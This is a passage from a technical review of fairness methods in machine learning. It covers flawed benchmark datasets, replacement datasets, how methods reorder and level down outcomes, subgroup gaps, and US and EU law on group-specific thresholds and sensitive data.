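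Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset from its source, the 1994 Current Population Survey, with exact incomes. They then varied the income cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000 and applied three fairness methods, including that of Hardt and colleagues, at each value. Meeting demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. With a training method that enforces demographic parity, the equal opportunity gap grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At high cut-offs, there were so few high earners that the margins of error made the methods hard to compare on equal opportunity.

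The results on Adult therefore come from a rather extreme version of the task. Most of the field's experiments use this dataset, so the usual estimates of how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is made fairer may be too low for decisions where the favourable outcome is more common.

COMPAS has more serious problems. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that it is a poor benchmark because nearly every column contains errors that depend on race. The label and some features are records of arrests, which reflect policing as well as crime, and the racial categories treat Hispanic as a race. Such data can also record new arrests only for people who were free to be arrested, so judges' earlier decisions affect who appears in it.

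Some problems come from how the COMPAS dataset was built. The two-year follow-up includes arrests after the original case had closed, although the score was meant to inform release before trial. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica also made a processing mistake that kept too many people who reoffended, which inflated the share of reoffenders in the two-year data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, credits COMPAS with drawing attention to unfair algorithms but describes several limitations of continuing to use it as a general benchmark.

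Bao and colleagues add that fair predictions would not guarantee fair outcomes, because judges can ignore them and each court decides how to act on a given score. COMPAS is also a flawed dataset, so narrowing a gap on it provides some evidence about a method but very little about criminal justice.

Cruz and Hardt left out both COMPAS and German Credit. They excluded German Credit partly because its coding makes it impossible to recover a person's sex reliably, so some of the 93 people counted as women in the example above may be men.

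Researchers keep using these datasets partly because earlier papers used them. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes Adult, COMPAS and South German Credit because they are arguably the field's de facto benchmark. Because these datasets have known problems, it also uses three of the tasks that Ding and colleagues created to replace Adult.

### Replacement datasets

Ding and colleagues published five replacement tasks for Adult, based on the American Community Survey. The tasks are to predict income, public health insurance coverage, whether a person has moved house, employment and commute length. Each task covers all 50 states and Puerto Rico over five years, which makes 255 datasets per task.

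Rankings also change with where the data come from. In the larger data, the effect of the same fairness method varied greatly between states, and a model trained in one state could become more or less fair in another. More data makes the measurements more precise, but it did not necessarily reduce the gaps between groups.

The new tasks are good tests for some fairness measures and groups but not for others. In the Fair Fairness Benchmark, the demographic parity gap between men and women was 0.2 points for predicting whether someone had moved house and 0.6 points for predicting employment, which left almost nothing for a method to correct. Cruz and Hardt used the same tasks to compare equalized odds between four racial groups, where the gaps can be much larger. On the income task, their most accurate model had a gap of 38 points with four groups and 16 points with two.

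*WCLD* (2023) provides a larger set of criminal cases than COMPAS, drawn from Wisconsin's circuit courts. Its size reduces the sampling noise that makes results on COMPAS unreliable, but it still records what the justice system did, so much of Bao and colleagues' criticism probably applies to it too.

### Reporting standards

Clearer reporting would reveal many of these differences. Each BiMi Sheet, a format designed by Defrance and colleagues, describes one version of a method's code in six parts: basic details such as the version and licence, a description of the method, the stage it works at and the models it works with, the type of fairness it aims for, programming requirements, and the datasets on which it has been tested. They published 24 sheets on a searchable website.

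A check of the toolkits' documentation found gaps for methods besides the prejudice remover. For AIF360's reweighing, the check did not find the general approach, the definition of fairness, whether the method handles more than two groups or whether it guarantees any level of fairness. The reject option documentation gave a definition of fairness but neither of the last two details. A researcher who relies on these pages can easily rank a method by a measure it was not designed to improve.

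Defrance and colleagues argue that no general leaderboard of bias mitigation methods can exist because the right definition of fairness depends on where a system is used. Their sheets describe each method, which helps readers decide which comparisons make sense. But a reader couldn't tell from a sheet that a researcher had tuned one method for a week and left another at its default settings.

Multiverse analysis addresses that part of the problem, and it need not involve running every combination. Simson and colleagues repeated their analysis on random samples of their results. A 1% sample, about 600 of the 61,440 combinations, was enough to identify the most important decisions almost perfectly, though it was much less reliable for the minor ones. A benchmark could publish the full spread of results from such a sample for each method, which would make it hard to present one lucky combination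 as typical.

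## Individuals, real decisions and the law

Better benchmarks would make comparisons between methods more reliable, but accuracy and group gaps leave out much of what matters to the people affected. Two methods with nearly the same scores can change the decisions of different people, and a method can close a gap by making the better-off group worse off. Evidence from real decisions is scarce but encouraging. In a set of public-policy problems, using a separate threshold for each group removed gaps with little loss of accuracy, and in a school dataset with more trustworthy labels, fairer models were also more accurate. Group thresholds and the reject option method are the hardest to defend legally because they use the protected attribute to decide each case.

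### Reordering within a group

A method that narrows the gap between men and women can also change which women are selected. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) measured this effect in *Reranking Individuals*. They trained a neural network on five datasets, applied seven methods, mostly in AIF360's versions with default settings, and compared the ranking of people before and after. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of people keeps its order and −1 if every pair swaps, so 0.8 means that one pair in ten has swapped.

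The table shows the share of swapped pairs within each group, calculated from their results for adversarial debiasing. It also shows the share of all people who received the favourable outcome under each method.

| Dataset | Pairs swapped by adversarial debiasing, disadvantaged and advantaged group | Selected by the original network | Adversarial debiasing | Equalized odds | Reject option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
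| Adult | 11%, 9% | 24.7% | 16.1% | 15.1% | 39.3% |
| COMPAS | 4%, 3% | 51.8% | 58.0% | 54.5% | 52.8% |
| Dutch census | 9%, 4% | 41.6% | 30.3% | 45.0% | 39.5% |
| Bar exam | 5%, 5% | 95.4% | 96.5% | 96.1% | 71.1% |
| School mathematics | 13%, 16% | 58.5% | 66.2% | 59.5% | 49.2% |

Reordering people can make a ranking better or worse. On the Adult dataset, the chance that a randomly chosen high-earning woman scored above a randomly chosen low-earning woman rose from 81.1% to 83.4% with adversarial debiasing. On the school data, which cover 649 pupils and treat boys as the disadvantaged group, the equivalent figure for boys fell from 81.9% to 75.7%, and the demographic parity gap grew from 10 to 57 points.

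Equalized odds post-processing and the reject option method don't change the scores, so their tau is always 1. This is misleading for equalized odds, because AIF360's version reverses decisions at random, regardless of the scores. With the reject option method, decisions do follow the order of the scores within each group.

Changes in the selection rate are a separate problem. A bank that can fund only a fixed number of loans cannot use a method that raises approvals from 25 to 39 in every 100 applicants. On the bar exam data, the reject option method lowered the selection rate by 24 percentage points and accuracy from 90.3% to 77.2%. Goethals and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how well methods rank people within each group, then setting the cut-offs to fit the number of places and the chosen fairness measure.

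They also proved that fair decisions can be made by applying a separate cut-off to each group's biased scores exactly when the bias leaves the order within each group unchanged. Suppose that women earn 10% less than equally educated men, and that a model's scores for women are 10% too low as a result. The scores still rank women correctly among themselves, so a cut-off of 0.50 for men and 0.45 for women undoes the bias completely. Reordering people within a group is justified only if the bias also distorts their order, as it would if an employer penalised mothers but not other women. The methods that reorder people do not check whether the bias has distorted the order.

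### Similar results for different people

*When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) compared methods tuned to similar accuracy and similar group gaps. On each of its five datasets, fewer than 9% of the people whose decision at least one method changed from the original model's had it changed by every method. This is a strict test, since a single unusual method is enough to lower the overlap. Still, an applicant's result depended heavily on which method was used, even though the methods scored similarly on the usual measures.

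Chance also affects whose decisions change. The researchers trained each method ten times. On COMPAS, adversarial debiasing changed 16.5% of decisions in an average run, but only 1.5% of people had their decision changed in every run. For group thresholds for demographic parity, the figures were 16.0% and 13.5%. The reject option method involves no randomness, so it always changed the same 13.6%. But on the Dutch census data it changed 47.7% of decisions, compared with 18.2% for group thresholds.

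The methods also differed in whether they improved one group's predictions or worsened the other's. On Adult, most of the methods for demographic parity worked mainly by reclassifying men as low-income. The reject option method predicted high incomes for only about 9% of people. Goethals and colleagues got 39% from the same method on the same dataset, using default settings instead of tuned ones.

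### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" more broadly than Fairlearn's guide does, to include methods that make every group worse off. Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can lower the threshold for Black patients to find more of their cancers, but this also causes more unnecessary scans. At some point the extra false alarms become unacceptable, and a gap remains. The hospital could close the gap by missing more cancers among white patients, but that would help nobody.

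This happens because fairness criteria require equality without specifying the level, and developers choose the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Reversing uncertain decisions in both groups reduces accuracy the least, whereas raising the disadvantaged group to the other group's level would mean reversing decisions the model is more confident about. Among the ten applicants, taking M2's job away equalized the true positive rates, and so did hiring M4 and F3. A report that gives only the gap shows zero in both cases.

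Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from the two main toolkits, using Fairlearn on Adult and AIF360's reweighing on German Credit. Both examples raised the disadvantaged group's rates and lowered the advantaged group's. In a starker case, the 2018 experiment with adversarial debiasing on Adult, the gap in true positive rates narrowed almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men.

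*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on five tabular datasets to see how general the pattern is. The table gives average rates over 32 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and base classifier.

| | Selection rate, advantaged | Selection rate, disadvantaged | True positive rate, advantaged | True positive rate, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
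| No method | 48.9% | 34.8% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Reweighing | 44.6% | 38.5% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 46.2% | 35.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Equalized odds | 46.5% | 39.2% | 66.0% | 63.1% |

They describe the result as a zero-sum trade-off, unlike earlier studies of images and text, where methods often lowered performance for all groups. Reweighing and equalized odds did not significantly reduce the disadvantaged group's selection rate in any of the 32 cases, while adversarial debiasing did so in four. Mittelstadt and colleagues also found gains for one group and losses for the other, so the disagreement is mainly over whether to call this levelling down.

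The main question is whether one group's loss produces a gain for another. If an employer has four jobs, hiring one more woman means hiring one fewer man. Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that do not help the other group, as in the cancer example. They propose minimum rates instead. A developer would require, say, that the system find at least 85% of cancers in every group, and then maximise accuracy. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) explains the difficulty with pure levelling up, which is that an organisation with unlimited resources could select everyone and would not need a classifier.

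Chen, Li and colleagues applied a newer method, MirrorFair, only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original decisions for everyone else. Accuracy stayed about the same in 28 of 32 cases, and the overall selection rate rose by 3.3 points, compared with 2.3 points under the ordinary version. However, the demographic parity gap was wider in half of the cases. By fairness measures, this is a worse result, although no group lost anything compared with the original model.

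Defenders of group criteria reply that the criteria were never meant to be the only standard. According to *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), equality between groups tests for structural injustice, in which one group bears more than its share of a system's failures. A lender who decided each loan by tossing a coin would pass that test but still lend badly. A developer therefore needs a separate standard for how well the system treats people overall. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines the two in one rule, which requires equality and sets a minimum for each group, so that no solution can push the better-off group below its minimum.

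Levelling down has also appeared in a deployed system. Under a legal settlement, Meta adjusts the delivery of some advertisements so that the audience they reach more closely matches the audience eligible to see them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports experiments with real advertisements in which the system reduced the differences that the settlement measures but raised the cost to advertisers, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement sets no minimum for the total number of people reached. Meta's system is not one of the five methods, but the same incentive exists whenever a gap is the only target.

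### Black women and other subgroups

Equal selection rates for men and women, and for Black and white people, do not guarantee that Black women are selected at the same rate as other subgroups. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of four subgroups and hires 20% of white men, 60% of white women, 60% of Black men and 20% of Black women. It hires 40% of men and 40% of women, and also 40% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants. Both demographic parity gaps are zero, yet a white woman is three times as likely to be hired as a Black woman.

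Chen, Sarro and colleagues tested all five methods (with equalized odds in place of equal opportunity) in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023), using five datasets with two protected attributes each. They first corrected for one attribute and checked the gap for the other, then corrected for both and measured the largest gap between any two of the four subgroups, such as white men and non-white women.

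| Method | Cases where correcting one attribute widened the gap for the other | Cases where correcting both narrowed the largest subgroup gap | Average change in the largest gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 49% | 90% | −3.0 points |
| Prejudice remover | 71% | 75% | −5.6 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 64% | 37% | −0.4 points |
| Equalized odds | 23% | 85% | −3.8 points |
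| Reject option | 85% | 7% | +10.4 points |

The reject option method did worst on both tests. Correcting for sex alone gives unfavourable outcomes to men near the cut-off. Non-white men are often near it, because being male is associated with higher scores and being non-white with lower ones. White women are also often near it, and they receive favourable outcomes, so the racial gap widens.

Of the five methods, reweighing narrowed the subgroup gap most reliably, and it barely reduced accuracy whether it corrected for one attribute or two. The prejudice remover reduced the gap most on average, but its F1 score fell by 7.4 points with two attributes, compared with 2.3 points with one. Results from one of the five datasets, which covers credit card customers, need caution because the study codes defaulting on a payment as the favourable outcome. Side effects on the other attribute were most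 common in that dataset.

In the 2025 study by Chen, Li and colleagues, the selection rate of the least favoured of four subgroups also rose significantly in 6 of 12 cases with reweighing and in 8 with equalized odds, and fell in none. Adversarial debiasing raised it in 4 cases and lowered it in 3.

Strict limits for every subgroup are harder to meet. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) limited how far any subgroup's selection rate could differ from the overall rate when predicting who has public health insurance. With a limit of half the overall rate, group thresholds met it at 78.3% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for the uncorrected model. The prejudice remover did not meet it at any strength tested, although it did well on gaps in average scores. This difference between scores and decisions also weakened the original method in 2012.

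### Accuracy costs in public policy

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from datasets that no one uses to make decisions. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, instead studied four public policy problems in which an organisation can help only a fixed number of people and wants a model to pick those most in need. They built features and trained many models for each problem, and tested every model on data from a later period than its training data, as an organisation would have to.

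They chose equal true positive rates as the goal, so that people in need would have the same chance of help in each group. They compared removing the protected attribute, six ways of resampling the data, a training method that constrains error rates, group-specific thresholds, and separate models for each group. To set the thresholds, they used data from one period to work out how many people to select from each group, holding the total constant, and applied those numbers to the next period.

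Group thresholds consistently removed the disparities, while results from the other methods varied widely from problem to problem. The same three researchers found little or no loss of accuracy when they applied such thresholds in several policy settings (*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, 2020).

These results agree with Cruz and Hardt's test on census data, and they come from a realistic task. They support only equality of opportunity among the five methods, because the comparison did not include the original form of reweighing, the prejudice remover, adversarial debiasing or reject option classification. A small loss in these problems does not guarantee a small loss in lending. In the credit-score study by Hardt and colleagues, equal opportunity cost the lender 7.2% of its profit. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani add that a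 fair result depends on both fair predictions and how officials act on them.

### Tests against better labels

Theory and simulations suggest that a fairness method can improve accuracy on the true labels even when accuracy measured on biased labels falls, but testing this on real people requires both kinds of label. Lenders and Calders produced such a dataset in 2023. They took records of school pupils with known exam results and asked people to guess from the other information who had passed. They primed the guessers in a way that biased them against boys. The guesses serve as biased labels and the exam results as better ones.

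Defrance, Buyl and De Bie trained several methods on the guesses, including the prejudice remover and group thresholds, and measured accuracy against both the guesses and the exam results. As the gap narrowed, accuracy fell against the guesses, which is the trade-off most benchmarks report, but rose against the exam results. The methods that looked best on the biased guesses did worse on the exam results, which are better labels. A benchmark that uses historical hiring decisions as its labels could therefore rank methods in the wrong order.

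*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses the same pupils to test a method in which the developer writes down an assumption about how the bias arose. This method beat the standard ones when evaluated against the exam results, but evaluating against the guesses wrongly made the standard ones look better.

This is the most direct evidence that fairness and accuracy need not conflict, but it comes from 856 pupils, and the researchers deliberately introduced the bias. Exam results may themselves be biased. The result is weak evidence about settings with more reliable labels, such as loan repayment.

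### United States law

Goethals and colleagues conclude that if bias does not distort the ranking of people within each group, a developer needs only a separate threshold for each group. They add that such thresholds may be unlawful, because two people who differ only in the protected attribute can get different decisions. The methods need that attribute at different stages.

| Method | During development | For each decision |
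|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Yes | Optional |
| Prejudice remover | Yes | Yes in the 2012 version, no in some later ones |
| Adversarial debiasing | Yes | Optional |
| Equality of opportunity | Yes, to set the cut-offs | Yes |
| Reject option classification | Yes, to set the band | Yes |

US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (disproportionately harming a group through a neutral rule that lacks sufficient justification). Separate thresholds for each group and the reject option method both reduce disparate impact through disparate treatment.

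In lending, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids creditors to consider attributes such as race and sex in any system for evaluating creditworthiness, with a limited exception for age. A lower cut-off for Black applicants would break this rule. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B also stops lenders from asking for most applicants' race or sex, so lenders who want to check their models often estimate race from surnames and addresses. Reweighing or adversarial debiasing would have to use those estimates.

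The disparate impact doctrine gave lenders a reason to try such methods anyway. Under it, a lender with a well-justified model may still be liable if a less discriminatory model would serve the same purpose equally well. In its *Supervisory Highlights* of January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that its examiners had used open-source debiasing tools to build alternatives to lenders' credit-scoring models. Some of the alternatives appeared to narrow disparities while predicting comparably well.

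Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amending Regulation B to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for this liability. Such a change weakens the legal reason to search for a less discriminatory model but leaves the ban on disparate treatment in place.

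Employment law is more explicit about thresholds. Since 1991, section 703(l) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting scores or using "different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a classifier's score counts as such a test, the provision rules out group thresholds and the reject option method. The text of Title VII also prohibits disparate impact, so an executive order cannot repeal that ban, and rejected applicants can still sue.

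The law is less clear on reweighing and adversarial debiasing. Section 703(l) concerns the results of a test, and these methods change how an employer designs one. But in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the case behind the 118-record dataset of fire department promotions, the Supreme Court held that a city could not discard test results because of the racial make-up of those who passed, unless it had strong evidence that keeping them exposed it to disparate-impact liability. An employer who replaces a working model because of the racial make-up of those it selects could face a similar argument. Lipton and colleagues' finding that such methods still treat groups differently, though indirectly, would help a plaintiff make that argument.

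### European Union law

EU law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. It allows some positive action, within limits the Court of Justice set in promotion cases. In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in departments where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that required an individual assessment and let a man's circumstances outweigh the preference. The reject option method resembles the first rule, because it gives everyone in the band the outcome assigned to their group. A version that sent those cases to a person for review would be closer to the second.

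Developers in the EU also need permission to hold the data. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include systems for recruitment and credit scoring. They may process special categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. Providers must restrict access to the data, must not pass them to others, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

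These conditions suit reweighing and adversarial debiasing, which can stop using the attribute before anyone uses the model. They are a poor fit for group thresholds, because a bank that applies such thresholds needs to know each customer's ethnic origin for as long as it uses the system, and Article 10(5) covers the provider that builds the system, not the bank that uses it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk category. Even if the law let banks process the data, using different cut-offs for different groups might still be direct discrimination.
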